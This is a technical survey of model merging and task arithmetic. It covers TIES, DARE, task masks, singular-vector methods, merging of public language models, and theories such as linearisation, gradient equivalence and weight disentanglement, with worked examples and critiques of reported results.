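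"TIES-Merging: Resolving Interference When Merging Models" argues that performance on a task depends mainly on the largest weight changes and their signs. Most of its evidence comes from models tuned with (IA)³, a method that trains only small vectors that rescale activations. Keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries preserved average performance across 11 tasks. Flipping the signs of those entries sharply reduced it, while flipping the signs of the other 80% had little effect.

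In another test, the signs came from a model trained on all 11 tasks together instead of from the election step. The merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. This shows how much merging could improve with better signs, but getting these signs required the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

### Random dropping and rescaling

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that deleting entries of a task vector at random often isn't disastrous, which suggests that tasks often don't depend on particular large entries. Their method, DARE, sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.05, −0.2) might become (1.2, 0, −0.4).

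The rescaling keeps each neuron's output right on average. If the inputs are x_j and the weight changes are Δw_j, the expected change in output is

Σ (1 − p) · [Δw_j / (1 − p)] · x_j = Σ Δw_j x_j.

The output from a single random draw can still differ from the average. The variance of this error is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions Δw_j x_j. For a neuron with 4,096 equal contributions of the same sign, the typical error at p = 0.9 is about 5% of the total. If the signs were random, the error would be about three times the total. DARE should therefore work when many small changes move an output in the same direction, as they tend to after fine-tuning on inputs like the training data.

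The error also shrinks as layers get wider, which fits Yu and colleagues' results. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of the maths model WizardMath all still worked with 90% of their changes deleted, but only the largest still worked with 99% deleted.

DARE, which deletes entries at random, usually did better than keeping only the largest entries, especially when deleting most of the vector. This seems to conflict with the idea that the largest changes encode the task, since randomly deleting 90% of the entries also removes about 90% of the largest ones. Both methods could work if the changes are redundant and many different subsets of them are enough for the task.

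DARE fails when the weight changes are large. Yu and colleagues computed a task vector for the coding model WizardCoder relative to Llama 2, although WizardCoder was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which had trained on 500 billion more tokens. Deleting 10% of that vector cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. They suggest using DARE when weights change by no more than about 0.002.

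DARE is less impressive as an aid to merging. The paper highlights a merge of instruction, maths and code models that scored 69.28 on following instructions with DARE and 69.03 without it, compared with 67.20 for the instruction model alone. DARE lowered the merge's school maths score from 58.5% to 56.5% and raised one of its two coding scores from 18.3% to 23.2%. DARE helped TIES more, perhaps because plain TIES did very badly on some pairs. For example, merging the instruction and maths models gave 15.8% on school maths with TIES alone, 36.2% with TIES and DARE, and 66.3% with plain addition.

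### Task-specific masks

Even a poor merged model may contain most of what the separate models learned. Wang and colleagues looked for it with masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that keep some entries of the summed vector and delete the others. For each weight, the mask for task t chooses whichever option is closer to the original task vector. Keeping the entry gives an error of |τ_sum − τ_t| and deleting it gives |τ_t|, so the rule is to keep it when

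|τ_t| ≥ c · |τ_sum − τ_t|,

where c is a threshold tuned for each task.

The vectors A and B above sum to (0.2, 0.35, −0.25). With c = 1, A's mask keeps the first and third entries, giving (0.2, 0, −0.25). B's mask keeps only the second, giving (0, 0.35, 0).

With 20 tasks and ViT-B/32, adding the masked vectors to the base model gave 90.6% average accuracy, compared with 91.3% for separate fine-tuning and 60.6% for plain addition. The masks need only one bit per weight per task, so storage fell from 57 to 8.2 gigabits. However, this produces a different model for each task, and choosing the mask requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

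Wang and colleagues conclude that the sum preserves the information for every task and that interference only prevents the model from using it. The recovery doesn't fully support this, because computing a mask requires the original task vector. With c = 1, the mask keeps only entries whose sign matches the task vector's, and it would do so even if the sum were random noise. Some of the recovered information must therefore come from the masks. A cruder mask that kept the positions of the largest 10% of entries in each task vector reached only 75.3%.

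The masks can also be used to build a single merged model. Wang and colleagues call a weight catastrophic if it appears in no task's mask and selfish if it appears in only one. Consensus Merging deletes both kinds from the sum of the task vectors. This raised accuracy on 20 tasks from 60.6% to 65.4% for ViT-B/32 and from 74.0% to 78.9% for ViT-L/14. Deleting a selfish weight removes something one task uses, but it also stops that weight from interfering with the other 19. The method would delete everything in a merge of A and B, because their masks have no entries in common. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) still uses both kinds of mask, combined with task vectors that account for how far the merged model lags on each task.

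### Methods that act on singular vectors

TIES, DARE and masks treat each weight separately, so they don't account for two matrices that respond to the same input through different weights. Working with whole weight matrices seems reasonable, since *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) reports that the task vector of the linear layers alone gives nearly the fine-tuned model's full performance.

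*Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi et al., 2024) splits each layer's weight difference into its singular vectors and reports that keeping only the most important ones shrinks the weight differences to 10% of their size while preserving 99% of accuracy. The useful part of the change therefore seems to lie in relatively few directions, even where the full difference has high rank.

The merging method TSV-Merge keeps the top 1/T of the singular vectors from each of T tasks. It then replaces the combined set with the closest set of mutually perpendicular directions. The first step makes the second possible, because a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. *Model Merging* (2026) finds that the two steps together help more than the sum of their separate effects. In its tests with 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, the overlap between singular vectors fell and accuracy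 rose each time.

Making the directions perpendicular reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it, because the inputs themselves don't turn. If two input directions are 60 degrees apart, the method turns each one 15 degrees away from the other. An input along task A's original direction then produces 97% of the response from A's change, and the response from B's change falls from 50% to 26% of full strength.

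Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, approached the problem by asking which tasks survive addition. For eight image tasks, they found no clear correlation between a task's improvement after merging and the cosine similarity of its vector with the sum. They then measured how much of each task's weight difference lay within the main output directions of the merged matrix:

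‖U_k U_kᵀ Δ_t‖_F / ‖Δ_t‖_F,

where U_k holds the merged matrix's top k output directions and Δ_t is the task's weight difference. This ratio had a correlation of 0.88 with the improvement, though that rests on only eight tasks. Digits, house numbers and traffic signs overlapped with one another and did well. Cars, textures and scenes overlapped less with other tasks and did badly.

Overlap can help as well as harm, so the better results on tasks with more overlap don't necessarily contradict the aim of TSV-Merge. *Task Singular Vectors* says that the size of the interaction depends on the angle between the singular vectors, and that the interaction may be constructive or destructive. Two datasets of digits probably need similar changes along the directions they share. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a related lesson from Marczak's group, that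 two whole task vectors can have a small cosine even when their main singular directions overlap substantially.

When task vectors are simply added together, directions that several tasks share become much stronger than those that only one task needs. Marczak and colleagues correct this with Iso-C, which replaces every singular value of the summed matrix with their mean, so values of 8, 3 and 1 would all become 4. A variant, Iso-CTS, also replaces the weakest shared directions with ones specific to individual tasks, which helps most when there are many tasks. *PACT* (2026) treats Iso-CTS and TSV-Merge as the best existing methods of this kind and compares the computation they require. For T tasks, Iso-C needs one singular value decomposition per layer and TSV-Merge needs T + 2, or 22 for 20 tasks.

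The success of these methods suggests that task information lies in directions spread over many weights. This could also explain why DARE works, since random deletion adds scattered noise to a matrix but leaves its strongest directions largely intact.

### Compressing many task vectors

Every task vector is as large as the model, so storing and using many of them takes a lot of memory. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that loading 72 fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 to learn how best to combine them can take more than 200 gigabytes. The paper's method compresses T task vectors into a smaller number, M, of basis vectors.

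Principal component analysis, the standard tool for this, works badly for addition because the sign of each component is arbitrary. Adding a component with a positive coefficient may therefore move the model away from the tasks it represents. Zeng and colleagues instead make each basis vector a weighted average of the original task vectors, with only positive weights. They choose the weights so that combinations of the basis vectors reproduce the originals as closely as possible. The optimisation uses only the dot products between task vectors, a T by T table for T tasks, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the size of the model.

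Using half as many vectors sometimes gave better results than the full set, and using a quarter kept up to 97% of the performance. This is less surprising for addition, because a single basis vector, the average of all the task vectors, is enough to reproduce their sum. Subtraction is harder because it requires reproducing one particular task vector. If T task vectors have equal length and are at right angles, even the best M basis vectors lose a share 1 − M/T of their total squared length, so halving the number of vectors loses half of it. The error guarantees that Zeng and colleagues give for subtraction depend on how well the basis reproduces the vector being subtracted.

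### Merging public language models

Most of these gains come from benchmarks where each model has its own well-defined task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether merging also works on the mixture of models that people publish. They used 12 public fine-tuned versions each of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. These included maths, finance and medical models, Italian and Japanese versions, a home-automation assistant and a model for judging offers on the TV show *Shark Tank*.

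For each base model, they merged 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, and all 12. They scored the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, medicine, common sense and multi-step reasoning. Their released code, mergeval, includes six methods, among them Model Stock, the averaging method from Jang and colleagues, and Subspace Boosting, which raises the smaller singular values of a merged update. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points, averaged over the four base models.

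| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged | Merges of 6 that beat the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 | 100% |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 | 63% |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | 87% |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 | 82% |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 | 8% |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 | 12% |

Plain task arithmetic was the only method that reliably gave a noticeable gain. The individual fine-tuned versions scored 1.11 points below their base models on average, and only a quarter of them beat the base. Merging six or more always produced an improvement, though a small one, of about one point.

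Hitit and colleagues also say that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four base models. Their figures can't support this, because they list 9 of the 12 individual versions of Qwen3 4B as better than the "best" one. The figures for the other three base models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The comparison with the base models doesn't depend on the "best" version's score.

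### Why the image results did not carry over

In the image experiments, a merged model scores higher when it keeps more of what each fine-tuned model learned, because those models had gained an average of 26 to 44 points on the tested tasks. The public language models had mostly been trained for something other than the 16 benchmarks and had become slightly worse at them, so a method that preserves more of each model's changes will also preserve more of that damage.

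The methods also moved the weights by very different distances. According to an appendix, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* averaged the task vectors in its task arithmetic rather than summing them. The vectors were nearly at right angles, so for 12 vectors of length L, the average has length of about 0.29L and the sum about 3.5L. When the vectors were summed instead, accuracy fell quickly as the scaling coefficient rose.

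Iso-C and TSV-Merge apparently started from something closer to the full sum of the task vectors. Replacing singular values with their mean cannot increase a matrix's Frobenius norm, yet the Iso-C models ended up several times as far from the base model as the task arithmetic models. Hitit and colleagues used a scaling coefficient of 1 for both methods, whereas Marczak and colleagues tune it on validation data. The poor results could therefore come from too large a step rather than the choice of directions. Hitit and colleagues also connect the losses to distance from the base model. A fairer test would compare the methods at equal distances or tune each one.

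The result for TIES is more convincing because the researchers tried scaling coefficients from 0.1 to 1.9. Accuracy fell steadily as the coefficient rose, so they used 0.1. They suggest that trimming and electing signs remove the small and opposing entries that would otherwise cancel out. With unrelated models, the large entries that remain may be mostly noise, and they build up under TIES.

Averaging may help simply because it reduces harm more than benefit. If each task vector brings a benefit proportional to the size of the step and a harm proportional to the square of that size, averaging n vectors at right angles keeps the average benefit but divides the average harm by n. The task arithmetic results fit this pattern closely, with the average change for n models within about 0.15 points of 1.2 − 2.3/n at every merge size, including single models. If this explanation is right, merging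 many more public models would add little, because the gain levels off at about 1.2 points.

Hitit and colleagues consider the mixture of models more important, arguing that methods based on singular vectors need tasks with distinct, consistent directions. To test this, they merged three maths and three medical versions of each Qwen model. The merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models, although Iso-C and boosted task arithmetic showed larger gaps for the 4-billion-parameter model. This suggests that maths and medicine interfere little, but it doesn't show that the singular-vector methods beat averaging when the tasks are distinct.

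Scale could matter too, since the larger CLIP model kept more of its gains and larger language models tolerated more deletion. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) examined merging in proprietary PaLM models with up to 64 billion weights but did not cover the newer singular-vector methods. The largest models in the mergeval study have 8 billion weights.

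## Why arithmetic on weights changes behaviour predictably

Task arithmetic works when adding a task vector changes a network's outputs on that task's inputs but not on other inputs. Neither orthogonal task vectors nor a network that responds linearly to weight changes guarantees this. The most likely explanation is that pre-training gives different kinds of input different internal features, so fine-tuning on one kind has little effect on the features the others depend on. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and the existing proofs cover much simpler networks.

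### Right angles between task vectors

A model with two weights is enough to show that merging nearly orthogonal task vectors doesn't always cause little interference. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) takes the common view that it does, because nearly orthogonal task vectors correspond to nearly orthogonal features.

In a linear model f(x) = θ·x, changing the weights by δ changes the output by δ·x. Suppose task A's weight change is (1, 0) and task B's is (0, 1). The changes are at right angles, but each raises the output by 1 on the input (1, 1). If that input belongs to task A, adding B's change alters A's answer.

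Task vectors that are not orthogonal can also be added without interference. The changes (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5. If task A's only input is (1, 0, 0) and task B's is (0, 1, 0), each change raises the output by 1 on its own task's input and leaves the output on the other task's input unchanged. Orthogonality is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding interference. Interference depends on how one task's change combines with the other task's inputs, which the angle between the two changes doesn't determine.

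The same condition applies to a layer of a real network. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) considers a layer tuned for one task, to which a second task's LoRA update B₂A₂ is added. If the rows of H₁ are the features that the first task's examples produce at that layer, the addition changes the layer's output on those examples by

B₂A₂H₁ᵀ.

This term is zero if every row of A₂ is at right angles to the first task's features, whatever the angle between the two updates. The paper's method sets A₂ before fine-tuning to keep the term small, then trains B₂ on the second task.

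In the two-weight example, gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Training on the input (1, 1) alone would therefore never produce the change (1, 0), but training on two inputs can. Suppose task A has the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), and training adds equal amounts of each. The total change then points along (1, 0). If task B's only input is (0, 1), its change is at right angles to A's, yet adding it raises the output on one of A's inputs and lowers it on the other.

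With a single training input per task, each weight change is a multiple of its input, so right angles between the changes rule out interference. Angles between trained task vectors therefore carry some information about interference, but not enough to guarantee its absence. The mixed evidence from LoRA fits this. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* reports that merged models became more accurate as the researchers made the updates more orthogonal. However, in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced the outputs of merged LoRA modules to be strictly orthogonal and found that this did not separate the concepts the modules represented, such as an object and a style.

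### Task vectors as gradients

A second explanation treats adding task vectors as an approximation to training on all the tasks together. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, start from one step of gradient descent. The gradient ∇L is the direction in weight space in which the loss L rises fastest, and a step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L. After one step on task t, the task vector is therefore

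τ_t = −η∇L_t(θ_base).

Adding the vectors for several tasks with scaling coefficient λ gives

θ_base + λ Σ τ_t = θ_base − λη Σ ∇L_t(θ_base).

The sum of the gradients is the gradient of the summed losses, so the right-hand side is one step of joint training with learning rate λη. Subtracting a task vector is one step of gradient ascent.

This result is exact only for one step that uses the whole dataset. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues describe that step as one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, because full-batch training takes one step per pass. Ordinary training uses smaller batches and takes many steps per pass (469 for MNIST's 60,000 training images in batches of 128), so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary epoch.

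A model with one weight shows how adding task vectors diverges from joint training after the first step. The weight starts at 0. Task A's loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and task B's is ½θ², which is lowest at 0. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, both methods reach 0.1 after one step. After two steps, training on A alone reaches 0.19 and training on B alone leaves the weight at 0, where B's gradient is zero, so adding the two task vectors gives 0.19. Joint training gives 0.18, because its second step includes B's gradient at 0.1, which moves the weight back towards 0.

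In general, the gap between the two methods after two steps is

λη² Σ H_t (g_t − λ Σ g_s) + terms of order η³,

where g_t is task t's gradient at the base model, the inner sum covers every task s, and the Hessian H_t describes how task t's gradient changes as the weights move. (*On Task Vectors and Gradients* prints the η² term with the opposite sign and without the leading λ, but the one-weight example confirms this sign.) The gap is small if the learning rate is small or the loss surfaces are nearly flat.

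More steps add more terms of this kind. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues prove an upper bound on the η² error for simple feed-forward networks. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and, for general activation functions, with the cube of a product that has one factor per layer. If each of 12 layers contributes a factor of 2, that cube is about 69 billion. The bound shows what the error depends on, but it is far too loose to guarantee a good merge in a deep network.

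By the end of training, a task vector may no longer resemble a scaled gradient. *DisTaC* (2025) uses the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. If the minimum is close to the base model, then g + Hτ ≈ 0, which gives

τ ≈ −H⁻¹g.

A fully trained task vector is therefore closer to the gradient divided by the curvature. It shows where training ended but not how quickly the loss rises around that point, which affects where joint training ends. In the one-weight example, training to the end gives task vectors of 1 for A and 0 for B. Their average is 0.5, which is also where joint training ends. If B's loss were nine times as steep, its task vector would still be 0 and the average would still be 0.5, but joint training would end at 0.1.

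Experiments suggest that real fine-tuning stays closer to the one-step case than this might imply. On seven image datasets, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues found that merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. Gradients from the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient, and the first epoch usually contributed the largest share of the total gradient length.

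They also cite their own experiments with a method that alternates short fine-tuning runs with merges. For a fixed amount of training, merging more often gave better results. The gradient account predicts this, since each merge lets the next round of training respond to the other tasks' changes.

The account also suggests that the scaling coefficient acts approximately like a learning rate, with an exact match only for the first step. *Task Vector Descent* compares scaling a finished task vector by λ with repeating the same training at a learning rate of λη. Both multiply the accumulated gradients by λ. However, early steps change later gradients, which adds corrections to the task vector. Scaling the vector multiplies these corrections by λ, while repeating the training multiplies them by λ². Halving a task vector therefore leaves the corrections twice as large as training at half the learning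 rate would.

Even an exact match with joint training would not explain why the tasks get along. To first order, a step on task B changes task A's loss by

−η g_A·g_B.

The step helps A if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they oppose each other. If they are orthogonal, A's average loss stays the same to first order, though some of A's outputs may improve and others get worse, as in the example with two inputs. This is the strongest argument for caring about orthogonality, but it applies only to small steps and average losses.

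### The linear regime

Ilharco and colleagues point out that any model made by task arithmetic is a weighted sum of the base model and some fine-tuned models. If a network's outputs depended linearly on its weights, the edited model's outputs would be the same weighted sum of those models' outputs. Networks are not linear in their weights, but they might be close to linear over the short distance that fine-tuning usually moves the weights.

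The first-order expansion makes this precise. It replaces the network with

f_lin(x; θ_base + τ) = f(x; θ_base) + τ·∇f(x; θ_base),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In this linearised model, the effects of several task vectors add exactly. In the original network they can interact. For example, if f = θ² and θ starts at 1, raising θ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.21. Doing so twice raises it by 0.44, slightly more than twice as much. The linearised model predicts 0.2 for one change and 0.4 for both.

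In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether this approximation explains task arithmetic in CLIP. They fine-tuned models on the eight image tasks that Ilharco's group used, then added the task vectors to the linearised model instead of the original. They also fine-tuned the linearised model and added those vectors. In each case they chose the best single scaling coefficient.

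| Fine-tuned as | Edited as | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Not edited | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary model | Ordinary model | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary model | Linearised model | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
| Linearised model | Linearised model | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

For ViT-B/32, linearising the ordinary task vectors cut average accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1%, which preserved only 38% of the gain over the base model. Linearity alone therefore can't explain how well the ordinary edited models perform. For ViT-L/14, 52% of the gain remained, so the linear part seems to account for more of the gain in larger models.

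Most of this loss comes from worse performance on each task rather than more interference. Linearising made the task vectors more compatible, and normalised accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.9% for ViT-B/32. Those figures imply that the linearised single-task models were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 93% for the ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning the linearised model recovers much of the lost single-task accuracy, because the weights can then be trained to suit the approximation. With ViT-B/32, merged accuracy was 76.5%, which is 5.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Subtraction also improved, with average accuracy on the target task falling to 10.9% instead of 24.0% and accuracy on ImageNet nearly the same. For ViT-L/14, the gain in merged accuracy was smaller, at 3.4 points. The method can also double memory use and make training take two to three times as long, according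 to work cited in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

Linearity helps task arithmetic but does not cause it. Making the effects of task vectors add exactly removes one source of interference, but a vector can still strongly affect inputs from outside its task.

### Linearity inside the network

A network can be far from linear as a whole even if each of its parts is nearly linear. Suppose 32 layers each multiply a signal by 1, and fine-tuning changes every factor to 1.02. Each layer's output is exactly linear in its own factor, but together the layers multiply the signal by 1.88, whereas the first-order expansion gives 1.64.

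In *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether moving a model's weights part of the way in a straight line from their base values to their fine-tuned values moves its output features the same fraction of the way. They used versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuned for maths, coding and translation. The relationship did not hold for whole models, but it held almost exactly for individual layers, attention blocks and MLPs.

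Dai and colleagues gave each part of the network the same input before and after the weight change, which makes the nearly linear response less surprising. With a fixed input, multiplication by a single matrix is exactly linear in its weights. An attention block or MLP combines only a few matrices, so when the weight changes are small, the interactions between them are small too. The result still allowed Dai and colleagues to calculate separate merging coefficients for each part of the network from 30 examples per task, and the resulting models beat standard task arithmetic.

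Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, ran a stricter test, passing each input through the whole network so that changes in early layers affected later ones. They took two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks and averaged their weights in various proportions. At each layer ℓ, the features were close to the same average of the two models' features:

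f^(ℓ)(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ α f^(ℓ)(θ_A) + (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(θ_B).

Researchers have found that averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base roughly averages their activations. They call this cross-task linearity and observed it in small image networks, vision transformers and T5. It lets us treat arithmetic on weights as approximate arithmetic on activations. The model θ_base + λ(τ_A + τ_B) lies halfway between θ_base + 2λτ_A and θ_base + 2λτ_B, so its activations should be close to the average of theirs. Similarly, the base model lies halfway between θ_base + λτ and θ_base − λτ, so subtracting a task vector should shift the activations by roughly the opposite of the shift from adding it.

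Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tested whether these activation changes were enough to change behaviour. They averaged the middle-layer features of two versions of ViT-B/32, each edited for a different task, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the unedited base model. The combined network did well on both tasks, while features from either edited model alone gave good results on only one. In ViT-L/14, they subtracted a task's feature change from the base model's features. Accuracy fell sharply on that task but stayed nearly constant on the pre-training task.

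The linear relation is only approximate. Linearising the task vectors in the CLIP experiments reduced accuracy, which would not have happened if the relation were exact all the way from the base model to each fine-tuned model. Small errors in the features may be enough to change which label the model predicts. The relation may also be weaker in large language models, since Dai and colleagues applied a similar measure to merged versions of Llama-2 and found clear departures from linearity in the full models.

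### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs only what they call weight disentanglement, whether or not the network is linear. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs D_t, and these sets don't overlap. A network is disentangled for a group of task vectors if

f(x; θ_base + Σ λ_s τ_s) = f(x; θ_base + λ_t τ_t) for x in D_t,

and if the output is the same as the base model's for inputs that belong to none of the tasks. In other words, an input from task t should get the same answer whether the model contains only τ_t or all the other vectors as well.

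A model can be disentangled without being linear in its weights. For example, f(x) = (θ₁x₁)² + (θ₂x₂)² is nonlinear in its weights, but if task A's only input is (1, 0) and task B's is (0, 1), changing θ₁ affects only A and changing θ₂ affects only B. Disentanglement also does not require good performance. A network would be perfectly disentangled even if each task vector made its own task's answers worse, as long as it left the other tasks' answers unchanged.

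Cross-task linearity gives only part of this property. Zhou, Chen and colleagues prove that, if the linearity holds for every pair of edited models and extends to larger groups, the merged model's output is a sum of terms, one for the base model and one for each task vector. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a task's term disappears on other tasks' inputs, so the tasks can still interfere with each other.

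To measure how far a real network departs from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the disentanglement error for two tasks as

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σ P[label from θ_base + λ_tτ_t ≠ label from θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂],

where the sum runs over the two tasks and each probability is over that task's inputs. If adding the second vector changes 5% of the labels on the first task, and adding the first changes 12% on the second, the error is 0.17. Calculating it needs inputs from each task but no correct answers.

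In ViT-B/32, the error was small near the base model and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best scaling coefficient is usually below 1. Linearised models had low error over a wider range of coefficients, and larger models were more disentangled than smaller ones. However, the measure covers only the two tasks being combined, so it misses side effects on control tasks. It also misses changes in the output that leave the predicted label the same.

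For linearised models, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also propose a mechanism. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_base)·∇f(x′; θ_base),

and it measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output on x. The total effect of linearised fine-tuning on any input is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training examples. If the kernel is near zero between satellite photographs and photographs of cars, learning to classify satellite photographs will leave the answers about cars alone.

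The kernel can be broken down into eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns of output across all possible inputs. The researchers prove that tasks won't interfere if each one uses only patterns that vanish outside its own inputs. They trained a model on satellite photographs and found that the patterns it used were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars. Localised patterns aren't always necessary, because patterns that extend to other tasks' inputs can cancel out there.

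### What pre-training contributes

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. ViT-B/32 networks trained on one task each averaged 48.5% accuracy across the eight tasks. Adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5%, almost the same as the 5.3% of the untrained network. They conclude that networks acquire weight disentanglement during pre-training.

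Training from random weights produced much worse single-task models and probably moved the weights farther, which weakens the comparison. Interactions between large changes could explain the failure even if disentanglement near the starting point were the same. But the researchers also trained linearised models from random weights, and accuracy fell from 27.8% on single tasks to 3.8% after addition. Interactions can't explain that drop, because the effects of task vectors in a linearised model add exactly at any distance, so the vectors must have affected inputs from other tasks.

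The gradient account alone does not explain this result. Adding one-step task vectors matches one step of joint training just as exactly for random weights as for pre-trained ones, yet task arithmetic worked only with pre-training. A full explanation must also cover why pre-trained models can learn tasks in a few compatible steps.

Experiments on cross-task linearity support the same conclusion. Zhou, Chen and colleagues varied the length of pre-training for a small image network from 0 to 20 epochs and kept fine-tuning the same. With more pre-training, the features of a weight-averaged model came closer to the average of the individual models' features. The length of fine-tuning mattered less. The match was also closer when the fine-tuning data included more examples from the pre-training task, which suggests that task arithmetic should work best on material similar to the base model's pre-training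 data.

### The charge of circularity

Weight disentanglement nearly restates the success it is meant to explain. Task arithmetic works if adding one task's vector doesn't disturb the other tasks, and disentanglement is that same property. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues themselves note that their definition is equivalent to their formal statement of task arithmetic.

The concept is still useful because it separates interference from poor single-task performance, and because researchers can measure it and trace it to pre-training. It also corrects the earlier idea that linearity was necessary. But Liu and colleagues are right that it describes an outcome without identifying which properties of the base model or the task vectors produce it.

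They propose task-feature specialisation as the source. In the ideal case, each task depends on its own set of internal features, and no two tasks share any. A feature here is the activation associated with one column of a weight matrix. Their proof uses the first-order expansion, under which task B's vector leaves task A alone if

τ_B·∇f(x; θ_base) = 0 for every x in D_A.

This generalises the condition in the opening example, where the gradient was the input. Training on B changes a feature's weights only if B's outputs depend on that feature, so τ_B is nonzero only for those features. A's outputs don't depend on them, so the gradient is zero wherever τ_B is nonzero, and every term in the product is zero.

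Unlike the definition, this explains why the arithmetic works, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complete specialisation rarely occurs. Related tasks almost certainly share features. The proof also depends on the linear approximation, which misses much of what ordinary fine-tuning does in CLIP.

Their evidence that real models are specialised is weak. They argue that specialisation makes the columns of a weight matrix orthogonal, and they show that the angles between columns in a pre-trained ViT-B/16 cluster tightly around 90 degrees. But random columns would do the same, because two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of that model, are typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle. A randomly initialised network would pass this test, even though task arithmetic fails on it.

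### Training for disentanglement

If disentanglement has causes that researchers can control, they should be able to increase it during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues do this with OrthoReg, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖_F².

The penalty is zero when the columns of every weight difference have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. It requires no data from other tasks. It acts within a single task's update, but the researchers argue that it also makes different tasks' vectors more orthogonal, and they observed this in ViT-B/16.

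With standard fine-tuning, OrthoReg raised accuracy after adding eight vectors from 70.3% to 73.4% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for ViT-L/14. For ViT-L/14, normalised accuracy rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference. Some of that rise came from worse single-task models. Dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that average single-task accuracy fell from about 94% to 88% for ViT-L/14 and from about 91% to 78% for ViT-B/32. Merged accuracy did improve, but by much less than normalised accuracy.

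Tuning only the attention matrices helped more than OrthoReg did. Attention-only tuning gave 78.1% for ViT-B/32, and adding OrthoReg raised this to 80.9%. OrthoReg's penalty affects the length of the columns as well as the angles between them, so these results don't show that orthogonality itself produced the improvement.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise interference more directly. In a linearised model, adding task B's vector changes the outputs on task A's inputs by an average squared distance of

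λ² τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B,

where G_A is the average of JᵀJ over A's inputs and J contains the gradients of the model's outputs. For the model f(x) = θ·x, this is just λ² times the average of (τ_B·x)². In the opening examples with λ = 1, it is 1 for the orthogonal changes that interfere and 0 for the changes with a cosine of 0.5 that don't. The matrix supplies the information about inputs that the angle between task vectors leaves out.

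The owner of task A can calculate G_A once and share it without sharing any data. The full matrix is far too large, since a single 768 by 768 layer would need about 348 billion entries. The method approximates each layer's part of G_A with two smaller matrices, which total about 1.2 million entries for this layer. It combines the matrices from all the other tasks, so the resources needed don't grow with the number of tasks. Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for addition and subtraction, with little sensitivity to the scaling coefficient. The method requires the tasks' owners to coordinate before fine-tuning, so it can't repair public models that are already trained.

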